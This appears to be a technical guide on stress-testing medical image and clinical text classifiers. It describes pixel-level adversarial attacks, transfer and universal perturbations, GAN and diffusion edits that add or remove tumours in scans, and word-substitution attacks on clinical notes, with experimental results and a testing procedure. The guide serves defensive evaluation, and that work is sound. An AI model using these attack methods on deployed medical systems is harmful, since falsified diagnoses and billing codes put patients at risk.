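Attackers without the model's weights rely on querying the model or on transferring images built on another model. The query-based Square attack alters square areas at random positions and keeps the changes that lower the correct label's score. Attackers can also combine the two methods. Liu describes how Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute on labels returned by a commercial-style online model, and more than 84% of the images they built on the substitute fooled the original.

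### The medical experiments of 2018 to 2022

Finlayson and colleagues trained their 2018 classifiers to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung on chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. All three used ResNet-50, a common *convolutional network*, which scans an image with small filters. Before the attacks, accuracy was 91.0% on retinas and 94.9% on chest X-rays. The researchers ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02. Attacks that used the classifiers' own weights cut accuracy to 0% on all three tasks, and the networks gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. Attacks built on separately trained copies cut accuracy to 0.01% on retinas, 15.1% on chest X-rays and, as already mentioned, 37.9% on skin.

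Their patches had more consistent effects. Transferred patches reduced accuracy to 3.9%, 9.7% and 1.4% on the three tasks. As a control, the researchers pasted in a patch made from a real image that the classifier strongly associated with the wrong label, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. Covering part of the picture therefore explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

In 2019, Ma and colleagues repeated the three tasks with the same type of network and looked for the smallest change an attack needed. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal images and chest X-rays with a limit of 1/255. They contrast this with everyday photographs, where attacks often needed more than 8/255. The comparison is loose because the 8/255 figure comes from another study's targeted attacks, whereas any error counted as a success against the medical classifiers.

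Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. One is that medical images are full of biological texture, so large areas of the picture affect the answer, including areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The other, to which they give more weight, is that networks designed for complicated everyday scenes are too large for simple medical tasks. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose far more sharply around the medical ones. Attacks also reduced accuracy more when there were more possible labels. With pixel changes limited to 0.3/255, FGSM left 16.3% accuracy on chest X-rays with two labels and 3.0% with four.

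The same experiments showed that these attacks are easy to detect. The network's internal response to an ordinary medical image is simple and covers a small region. An attack moves the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant areas, so the internal values differ from those of any normal image. Ma and colleagues scored detectors by *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple detector that used values from one internal layer scored above 0.98 against every attack, whereas detectors for everyday photographs often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. However, none of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector. Liu mentions a later method by Yao and colleagues that changes the network's answer while keeping the internal values within their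 normal range.

Bortsova and colleagues measured how effective these attacks remain when the attacker must rely on transfer. They trained many versions of two convolutional networks, varying whether the attacker's model and the target shared a design, ImageNet pre-training and training images. The table gives the target's AUC before and after the attack, averaged over FGSM and PGD.

| Attacker's model compared with the target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
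|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, both pre-trained | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Different design, both pre-trained | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Same design, neither pre-trained | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Same design, neither pre-trained, different training images | 0.86 → 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.67 |
| Different design, neither pre-trained, different training images | 0.86 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.74 |

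The top row matches the set-up of Finlayson and colleagues, so their transfer results are close to the best an outsider could achieve. Pre-training increased transfer most on retinal images, where it had also improved the classifier's accuracy most. On lymph-node slides it didn't improve accuracy, and it reduced transfer. This is probably because pre-trained networks resemble each other only to the extent that they keep what they learned from everyday photographs.

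Bortsova and colleagues also checked that the perturbation's pattern caused the drop in performance. They shuffled each perturbation's values to random positions, which keeps the size of the change but destroys its structure. With shuffled noise at ε = 0.02, the retinal AUC was 0.85, almost the same as without an attack.

These results partly contradict those of Ma and colleagues. When attackers had to develop the pixel changes on a different model and transfer them to the target, the changes became visible before they were large enough to do most of their damage. This suggests that medical classifiers are easy to attack mainly for someone who has the model's weights.

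### Are transformers safer?

*Vision transformers*, which cut an image into squares and relate every square to every other, have since replaced convolutional networks in many uses. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues compared the two on slides of kidney and stomach cancer in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022). They trained on slides from one set of patients and tested on slides from another hospital. Before the attack, both networks distinguished kidney cancer subtypes with an AUC of about 0.96. Under PGD at three increasing strengths, the convolutional network's AUC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429, while the transformer's fell to 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827. The researchers concluded that pathology products should use transformers.

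Their result applies only to an attacker who can alter the pixel values after the software has opened the file. The strongest of the three attacks had ε = 0.0015, which is 0.38 of one grey level if brightness runs from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the attacked image would round the entire change away.

At ε = 0.1, about 25 grey levels, the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. PGD succeeded on 64.0% of image tiles against the convolutional network and 60.9% against the transformer. Even those figures may be too low, because AutoAttack, which includes PGD and so should do at least as well, succeeded on only 54.9% and 55.8%. Either some attacks did not run at full strength or the tests counted success differently.

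Zbrzezny and Grzybowski cite work outside medicine by Mahmood and colleagues, which found that transformers are as susceptible to white-box attacks as convolutional networks.

### What current models do under attack

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows no general improvement in undefended models. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that AutoAttack with ε = 4/255 reduced normally trained classifiers to 0% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) on every dataset it tested. Models trained on attacked images kept between 57% and 74%. Newer systems that answer in text have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) found that PGD on the image cut the accuracy of fine-tuned medical vision-language models to about 25%.

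*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most informative recent test. A *foundation model* is a large network that turns an image into a general-purpose list of features, from which developers build many separate classifiers. A weakness in one foundation model can therefore affect every product built on it. Wang and colleagues attacked seven foundation models, all transformers.

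A single fixed pattern cut the accuracy of a nine-label tissue classifier on new images from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from random guessing among nine equally common labels. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Computing the pattern took about 13 minutes and used 900 images and one model, UNI2-h. The program searched for the pattern that made an altered image's features as different as possible from the original's, without aiming at any particular wrong label.

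The same pattern also worked on models that were not used to calculate it. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. The pattern even transferred to convolutional networks, with KimiaNet's accuracy falling from 92.8% to 46.9% on one dataset.

These results make the 2022 comparison much less reassuring, although the attacks were much stronger. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of 20 grey levels, roughly 50 times the largest of the three main settings used by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues. Wang's team describes the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but says the changes are clearly visible in another dataset.

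Tests on single tiles can also overstate the effect on a diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues fed attacked tiles to SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides, its overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. But its accuracy in predicting oestrogen-receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

All these experiments used research models and mostly public data, so they do not show how often any commercial product fails. A hospital or vendor has to measure that itself.

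### How to run the test

The procedure below combines recommendations collected by Bortsova and colleagues with settings from the experiments above. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not official standards.

1. Write down the clean accuracy, and attack only images that the classifier gets right. With 1,000 of them, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about three percentage points.
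2. Choose several values of ε for each type of image, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues found that the same change was easier to see on chest X-rays than on retinas or tissue. They recommend asking medical experts, who do not know which images are altered, to judge what is visible. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had one doctor look at three tiles, which is too few to set a limit.
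3. State ε in grey levels of the stored file. A value of 0.02 means about five levels if the software scales brightness from 0 to 1, but only about two and a half if it scales from −1 to 1.
4. Run FGSM, then PGD with 20 steps of size ε/10. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and add AutoAttack as a check on your settings.
5. Use at least five random restarts. If each run had an independent 60% chance of breaking an image, one run would leave 40% of images standing and five would leave about 1%. Real runs are not independent, so add restarts until the result settles.
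6. Simulate an outsider as well. Build transfer attacks on substitutes with different designs, pre-training and training data, and run a query attack with a stated number of queries.
7. Repeat the strongest attack with its values shuffled, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of ordinary noise.

Transfer tests should include FGSM as well as PGD. In retinal experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, FGSM transferred better. It lowered the AUC to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for PGD at the same ε. A likely explanation is that PGD's many small steps fit the change too closely to the attacker's model.

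The report should give robust accuracy at every ε alongside clean accuracy, and count missed disease separately from false alarms. A measure of visible change is also useful, such as structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. Bortsova and colleagues warn that no similarity score has an accepted threshold for "invisible", so these scores cannot replace human viewers.

### Faults that make a result unreliable

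Testing with weak attacks is the most common way to make a classifier look safe. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) used FGSM and short runs of PGD, and states that this is not a comprehensive assessment. It also averages its results over attack strengths, which can hide the strength at which a model's accuracy collapses. A quick check is to raise ε well past the point where the pixel changes become obvious. Accuracy should fall to almost zero, and if it does not, the attack is probably broken. The attack is also suspect if PGD does no better than FGSM when the tester has the model's weights.

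Testing how well attacks transfer from a single architecture can also mislead. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven networks and report that attacks built on one network succeeded about 81% of the time on others of the same family. An attack that combined the gradients of several networks reached 92%.

However, those percentages come from seven networks that had been trained only on everyday photographs, not on the medical tasks. Curl and colleagues also counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. A network that never learned the labels gets most images wrong even without an attack, so the success rate was bound to be high. This may also explain their main finding, that success had almost no relation to the size of the change. Their advice to report several metrics is sound, but we can learn little from the experiment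 about trained medical classifiers.

Preprocessing can make a test overstate or understate the danger of an attack. Hospital software may resize, compress or rescale an image before the classifier receives it, and any of these steps can erase the attacker's faint pattern. If the attacker can reach only the file, a test that adds the pattern after preprocessing overstates the danger. The tester should save the attacked image in its normal format, reopen it and send it through the whole product.

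Preprocessing that stops an existing attack may not stop one designed to get around it. Wang and colleagues put a blurring filter in front of their seven models, and it largely stopped the original pattern. They then computed a new pattern with the filter included in the calculation, and accuracy fell sharply again on all seven. In a fair test, the tester therefore also includes the product's preprocessing when computing the attack. If the software cannot compute gradients through a step such as compression, the tester can substitute a smooth approximation of it while building the attack, then measure the result on the real product.

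## Testing against scans altered to add or remove disease

Some attackers use a program to add a tumour to a healthy scan or replace a real tumour with normal tissue. The altered scan looks genuine but misrepresents the patient's health. The attacker wants people to see the added tumour or normal tissue, so the limit ε on the change to each pixel does not apply.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) explain in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* why such edits are harder to catch than invisible noise. If noise makes a program report cancer on a normal mammogram, a radiologist still sees no cancer in the image. An edited scan shows the disease that the program reports, and it keeps the patient's own anatomy, unlike a substituted scan.

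Editing the scan also gives an attacker an advantage over falsifying the radiology report. A second radiologist can correct a false report by checking the scan, but would probably make the same wrong diagnosis as the first if the scan itself had been edited. An intruder in an image archive therefore has more reason to add or remove signs of disease than to add invisible noise.

### How a program edits a finding

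A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether each image is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until generated images are hard to tell from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to an attack.

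*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) used GANs to add and remove lung nodules, small round masses that can be cancerous. A CT scan of the lungs can contain 157 million voxels, or 3D pixels. That was far too many for the GANs of the time, so the program worked on a cube 32 voxels wide around the chosen spot. It blanked out the middle of the cube, and a generator filled the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The generator used to add nodules had trained only on ones 10 to 16 mm across, so it filled the gap with a large nodule. The generator used to remove them had trained on tiny benign nodules, so it filled the gap with nearly normal tissue. The program then added noise to hide any blurring and pasted the cube back into the scan. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card, using scans from a free public dataset.

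Newer editors often use *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise to images and a network learns to predict that noise so it can be removed. To edit a scan, the program adds a limited amount of noise, which leaves the broad anatomy in place, and then removes it while a text description guides what appears. Some commercial image generators accept a scan and a typed request, so users don't need to know machine learning.

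### Edited CT scans and mammograms

Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 complete CT scans without telling them that a program had added nodules to 30 of the scans and removed every nodule from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They found no cancer in 81 of their 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. That is 90% by patient, although the paper gives 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the 20 unaltered scans.

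The winning program from a $1 million lung-cancer competition did no better. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and in only four of the 30 with nodules removed.

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered. According to the paper's introduction, added cancers still deceived them 60% of the time and removed cancers 87%, but the results section gives 70% and 90%. The trial had only five scans of each altered type, so neither pair of figures is precise. Both pairs suggest the warning helped more with added cancers, probably because a removed cancer leaves nothing to inspect.

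The researchers also tried a simpler forgery, pasting copies of real nodules into ten scans. One of the radiologists, who knew to look for fakes, identified all ten as fake. The copies cut across airways and had the wrong noise texture. The same radiologist also called three of ten genuine cancer scans fake.

Zhou and colleagues used GANs to add or remove cancer on mammograms, then tested a classifier on altered versions of images it had originally read correctly. Its answer changed for 251 of 363 images (69.1%). It changed for 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer added, so the combined rate mostly reflects the added cancers.

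Five breast-imaging readers judged whether each mammogram in a set was real, when half had been altered. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. They then trained by viewing 100 genuine images beside their altered versions, with the differences shown, before judging a new set.

| Reader's experience | Altered images identified, before and after training | Genuine images identified, before and after training |
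|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years caught more fakes but also rejected more genuine images, and the least experienced reader got worse at spotting fakes. A hospital should not rely on a short training session to protect it.

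### Reader studies of generated images

Recent studies have tested images from widely available generators. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study by Tordjman and colleagues with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images that included some made by ChatGPT, and only 41% of them noticed AI-generated images without prompting. Once they knew, they told real from generated images with an average accuracy of 75%, ranging from 58% to 92%, and experience made no difference. The generated X-rays often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, very symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures.

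Those X-rays were entirely artificial. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared X-rays generated from text alone with X-rays made by a method closer to editing, in which the generator receives a real, normal X-ray and a description of the disease to add. Four radiologists identified as fake 56.1% of the X-rays made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of genuine X-rays fake.

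That false-alarm rate would make visual screening impractical. If 100 of 100,000 X-rays were edited fakes, radiologists performing at these rates would flag 34 of them, along with about 7,600 genuine X-rays. This is only a rough estimate, because 80% of the X-rays in the experiment were fake, and radiologists may be less suspicious in ordinary work.

When the radiologists saw a fake they had missed beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake about 80% of the time. An investigator who suspects fraud should therefore ask for the scanner's original copy and any earlier films to compare with the suspect scan.

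The problem extends beyond X-rays to MRI scans. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists identified only 19.3% of the synthetic MRI images as synthetic and mistook 16.7% of the real ones for synthetic, which is close to guessing.

Software can detect fake medical images better than specialists can. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that three specialists were 69% to 74% accurate at recognising wholly synthetic images, while a purpose-built detector scored 90% to 96% on the same test. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on real scans that ten current image editors had altered to add or remove disease. It was 99.2% accurate when its training covered all ten editors and 93.9% when it covered only six. With six, it also wrongly flagged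 about 7% of genuine scans. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, was 69% accurate. Neither study tested its detector on images designed to evade it.

### Is a changed finding an error of the model?

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, distinguishes a model that misreads a real image from a model that receives a false one. A scan with a convincing added tumour shows a tumour, so a classifier that reports the tumour has read the image correctly.

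The mammogram results support this view. When Zhou and colleagues labelled each altered image by its new appearance, the classifier's AUC was 0.94 on the altered images, compared with 0.82 on the genuine ones. People also read false images well. The radiologists in Tordjman's study diagnosed both real and generated X-rays with about 92% accuracy, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

Attack success rate is a poor measure of a classifier's quality on these scans. A perfect classifier would report every convincingly added tumour, giving the attacker a 100% success rate, while one that misses most tumours would seem to resist the attack. Training a classifier to ignore convincing fake tumours would also make it miss real ones. Testers should therefore keep edited findings out of the robust accuracy figure.

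The patient suffers the same harm either way, though, and a hospital can reasonably expect a product to reject a tampered file. Edited findings therefore belong in a test of the whole system, which checks whether anything stops the false scan before someone acts on it.

Testers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by showing the altered scans to clinicians who don't know about the changes. If the clinicians also see the new finding, the image is at fault. If they still give the original diagnosis but the program changes its answer, the program is wrong. Zhou's readers judged only whether the images were real, so that study can't show which kind of failure occurred.

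Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, designed an attack to make a classifier err while preserving the X-ray's true diagnosis. A public diffusion model redraws a chest X-ray according to a short text prompt that contains a placeholder word. The attacker uses the classifier's gradients to adjust how the software converts the prompt into numbers, until the classifier misclassifies the redrawn X-ray. The attacker does not change the diffusion model or the classifier.

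The attack reduced the AUC of three multi-disease classifiers from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 73.8% of these images, so about a quarter may show a changed finding rather than a model error. In a simpler test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the reading stayed the same for 95.9%. Pal and colleagues call this an initial check and recommend repeating it with several radiologists.

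They also report that their attack did more damage than FGSM and PGD, but the comparison looks unreliable. On one atelectasis classifier, PGD lowered the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.75, less than FGSM did, so they probably did not run it at full strength.

The defences tested were weak. JPEG compression raised one classifier's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.46. Retraining the classifier with attacked images as 75% of the adversarial training mix raised its AUC under attack to 0.54, still well below its 0.80 on clean images. Anyone repeating the test should also redraw X-rays with an ordinary prompt, to check how much of the drop comes from the redrawing alone.

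### Signing scans at the scanner

A digital signature is a suitable defence against edited findings because it can prove that a scan has not changed since the scanner produced it. The scanner computes a *hash*, a short string of digits that depends on every pixel, and encrypts it with a private key. The receiving software computes the hash again and uses a matching public key to check it against the signed one. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so the check catches invisible noise as well as an added tumour. Unlike a trained detector, the check does not depend on which editing tool the attacker used.

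Hospitals store most scans in DICOM, a standard format that already supports digital signatures. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) includes an optional creator signature, which verifies that the pixels have not changed since the file was created. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) also describes a signature for the technician or physician who approves the image. That edition still permits MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash functions for which researchers have found ways to make two different files with the same hash. A buyer should ask for the newer SHA-2 family.

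Mirsky and colleagues found in 2019 that some suppliers offered digital signatures, but had not seen a hospital archive use them. With a hospital's permission, they hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the network in 30 seconds, then intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. Encryption would protect a scan in transit, but a signature also protects it in storage. In 2026, both RSNA and Wang and colleagues still recommended signatures, which suggests that signatures are not yet routine.

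A signature reveals only tampering that happens after signing, so it would miss a pattern stuck on the camera lens. It also does not stop an intruder who has taken over the scanner's computer or anyone who has stolen the private key. Malicious software in the radiologist's viewer could alter the picture after the signature is checked. If the signature covers only the pixels, an attacker can file one patient's genuine scan under another patient's name.

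Many images also arrive without a valid signature for innocent reasons. Older scanners may not produce one, and a phone photograph or an exported JPEG has none. Compressing or resizing a scan changes its pixels, so the software must check the signature on the original file before either step. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2022) requires software to remove some signatures when passing a file on. If a product accepts unsigned scans without further checks, an attacker can get an altered scan accepted by deleting its signature. Trained detectors may be useful for files without a valid signature, by flagging when to request the original.

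Another option is a *watermark*, a faint signal hidden in the image. Tampering disturbs the signal, which can show where the image was edited. However, watermarks add noise that might affect a diagnosis, and Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device that used them.

A tester can check signature handling with a few prepared files, without building a generative model.

| Test file | What the product should do |
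|---|---|
| Genuine signed scan | Analyse it |
| Signed scan with one pixel changed | Reject it and alert staff |
| Scan with its signature deleted | Hold it until someone confirms its source |
| Scan signed with an unknown key | Reject it and alert staff |
| Signed scan filed under another patient's name | Reject it, which requires a signature that covers the patient's identity |

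## Testing clinical text classifiers against changed words

Hospitals use text models to sort documents and extract facts from them. Some models assign billing codes to discharge summaries, some rank referral letters by urgency, and others mark each disease and drug in a note (*named entity recognition*). Older systems are small networks trained for one job. Many newer ones are large language models instructed to return a label. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, such models sorted real eye referrals with an average accuracy of 68.7%. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) used an open language model to extract polyp findings from reports, then applied fixed rules to set the follow-up date. The recommendations were correct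 for 96% of patients at one English hospital trust and 93% at another.

A clinic that wants a better-paid code writes the text itself, and changed words, unlike planted instructions, can work against any text classifier.

### How an attack chooses its words

The standard attacks all find the words that most affect the classifier's answer, try replacements, keep the most damaging one that passes a similarity check, and repeat until the label changes.

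*Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) describes two character-level attacks, which misspell words. *DeepWordBug* needs only the model's output scores. It ranks words by how much the score shifts when a word changes, or when the model receives only the text up to that word or only the text from it onwards. It then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the top-ranked words. *HotFlip* needs the model's weights, and uses the gradient to estimate which letter or word change would raise the loss most. It keeps several promising combinations of changes as it searches, because the best single change may not be part of the best combination.

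Misspellings work as attacks because these models process words differently from people. A model with a fixed word list treats any spelling not on the list as a blank. BERT, a widely used network trained to fill in missing words, splits unfamiliar words into fragments. A misspelled word produces fragments that rarely occurred together in training.

Word-level attacks try to replace words with synonyms. *TextFooler* uses a table that stores each word as a list of numbers, with words used in similar ways close together. It considers the 50 nearest words, then drops any that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's overall similarity score too much. *BERT-Attack* instead considers 48 words that BERT predicts would fit in the same place. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), TextFooler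 requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.878, where 1 means identical, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2 and may replace up to 40% of the words.

Suppose a classifier flags notes that report a drug reaction, and gives the invented note "Rash and fever since starting amoxicillin" a 92% probability. A TextFooler-style attack might go like this:

1. The program deletes each word in turn. Without "rash" the probability falls to 60%, without "amoxicillin" to 71% and without "fever" to 85%, so it starts with "rash".
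2. It looks up the neighbours of "rash". It drops "hasty", which is an adjective. "Eruption" passes the checks and lowers the probability to 66%.
3. The label has not changed yet, so the program keeps "eruption" and moves on to "amoxicillin". The brand name "Amoxil" lowers the probability to 44%, and the classifier no longer flags the note.

"Rash and fever since starting amoxicillin" and "Eruption and fever since starting Amoxil" describe the same reaction, so a classifier that labels them differently has made a real error. But the neighbours of "amoxicillin" in a word embedding could easily include "ampicillin", a different antibiotic. BERT-Attack could replace "rash" with "chills", which fits the sentence but is a different symptom.

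### What is particular to medical text

Many medical names consist of several words, and an attack that replaces one word at a time can change their meaning. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) shows a general-purpose attack turning "pulmonary eosinophilia" into the much vaguer "pulmonary disease". Mondal's own program recognises the whole name and replaces it with "Loeffler syndrome", a synonym from a medical vocabulary.

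The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a common source of such synonyms. This US government collection links the names that different vocabularies use for one concept, but it also links concepts that are merely related. In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) used the "most similar or related" UMLS term as a replacement, so some replacements may not have been true synonyms.

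Numbers, units and negation need particular care because a tiny edit can multiply a quantity or reverse a statement's meaning. The examples below assume that the classifier's output depends on the edited detail.

| Change | Example | Should the output stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple misspelling | "amoxicillin" → "amoxicilin" | Yes |
| Misspelling that makes another word | "ileum" (bowel) → "ilium" (hip bone) | Only if the context shows which one the writer meant |
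| Another name for the same disease | "heart attack" → "myocardial infarction" | Yes |
| Number written out | "21-year-old" → "twenty-one-year-old" | Yes |
| Dose converted to another unit | "0.5 g" → "500 mg" | Yes |
| Unit changed alone | "5 mg" → "5 g" | No |
| Negation reversed | "denies chest pain" → "reports chest pain" | No |

A test should also include small word changes that alter the meaning, such as adding "denies". A model that ignores small changes would pass every synonym test but miss these. *Leveraging electronic health records for atrial fibrillation cohort generation* describes a hand-made set of such cases, with negated mentions of the disease, other heart rhythm disorders, and reports containing two contradictory heart tracings. Zecevic and colleagues scored negated findings, such as "no adenocarcinoma", as a separate field.

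### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

The best-known attacks on medical text are dated because they targeted small networks that large language models have replaced in many uses. They still show how a deliberate search for word changes can fool a classifier.

Raja and Tuwani's *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020) describes an attack on a network that assigns the 50 most common billing codes to discharge summaries. On average, 62% of the network's five top-ranked codes were correct. Typos in 30 of a summary's roughly 1,400 words cut this to 37.7% when the attack used the network's gradient to select the words, but only to 56.7% when it selected them at random. The attack aimed to cause any error rather than a specific one, so it does not show that a clinic could obtain a particular expensive code.

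Araujo and colleagues tested BERT models on abstracts from BC5CDR, a dataset of 1,500 articles with labelled diseases and chemicals. Mondal attacked six classifiers that decide whether a sentence reports a harmful drug effect, using one dataset of tweets and another of medical sentences. Mondal's method, BBAEG, tries synonyms first, then misspellings, and finally numbers written as words. The table gives accuracy for Mondal's tests and F1 for Araujo's. F1 combines the share of names marked by the model that are correct with the share of true names it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

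| Task and model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names, BERT (Araujo) | Synonyms | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| | Neighbouring key | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Two letters swapped | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Chemical names, BERT (Araujo) | Synonyms | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| | Neighbouring key | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| | Two letters swapped | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Drug effects in tweets, BioBERT (Mondal) | BBAEG | 0.86 | 0.37 |
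| Drug effects in tweets, RoBERTa (Mondal) | BBAEG | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Drug effects in medical sentences, BioBERT (Mondal) | BBAEG | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Drug effects in medical sentences, RoBERTa (Mondal) | BBAEG | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Araujo's team used a program that made one change to each medical term it recognised, so the drops reflect many changes, but not a search for the most harmful ones. In a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, synonyms did no harm. The correlation with human ratings rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.84, perhaps because some replacements happened to match words in the other sentence.

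How a model breaks up words also affects how well it handles changes to them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) found that ELMo, an older network that builds its representation of each word from the word's letters, withstood swapped letters better than BERT.

### When the model is right to change its answer

All these figures are valid only if the correct answer stayed the same after the words were changed. As with edited scans, if the clinical meaning has changed, a model is right to change its answer, but the test wrongly counts this as a successful attack.

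Moradi and Samwald give an example of a successful attack on a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. The first statement reported a heart tracing typical of a certain kind of heart attack, and the second said that the patient had an "acute" one. When the attack changed "acute" to "severe", the model's answer changed from "follows" to "neutral". They count this as an error and describe the meaning as preserved. But "acute" means sudden or recent, and the tracing does not show how severe the heart attack was, so "neutral" looks like the better answer.

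Studies of everyday English suggest that such faults are common. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the meaning of film and business reviews. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the other attack's averaged 2.70. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

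Hauser and colleagues estimated that even fewer attacks preserve the meaning. Crowd workers agreed that the meaning survived in only 24% of TextFooler's individual word swaps and 7% of BERT-Attack's. An attack usually needs several swaps, and all of them must be valid. If each has a 24% chance of being valid, two are both valid about 6% of the time and three about 1%. By this reasoning, 96% to 99% of the successful attacks from four programs did not preserve the meaning. The calculation treats swaps as independent and uses a strict threshold for validity, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the conclusion that most of these attacks did not preserve the meaning.

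*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, seems to contradict this. Its human judges gave attacked film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time. Both results can be true, because a negative review usually stays negative when a word is replaced with a clumsy synonym. Classifier tests need the correct label to stay the same, and how often it does varies by task. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people correctly labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples on pairs of questions.

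Mondal had two biomedical experts run this check on medical text, labelling 100 attacked examples from each dataset. Their labels matched the originals for 94% of BBAEG's tweets and 90% of its medical sentences, compared with 85% and 78% for TextFooler. The changed words may therefore have altered the correct label for up to about a fifth of TextFooler's medical sentences, though some mismatches could be the experts' mistakes. A tool that extracts doses or dates needs a stricter check, since these can change while the diagnosis stays the same.

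Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for experts. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. They used programs that estimate whether one text implies another, and accepted a rewording only if it and the original implied each other. Of 2,000 rewordings of medical questions, 1,776 passed, and a clinician then rejected only 15 of those. The method looks promising, but the rewordings came from a language model told to preserve every fact. An attack that searches for failures would probably produce more rewordings that wrongly pass the filter.

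Rules about what is medically possible are even weaker, because a plausible set of answers can still describe a different patient. Liu applied 247 such rules to attacked questionnaire answers, and 97.6% of the results were plausible.

Testers should have clinicians review a random sample of successful attacks without seeing the model's answers. Testers can then report the attack success rate before and after removing the examples the clinicians reject.

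### Training on attacked text

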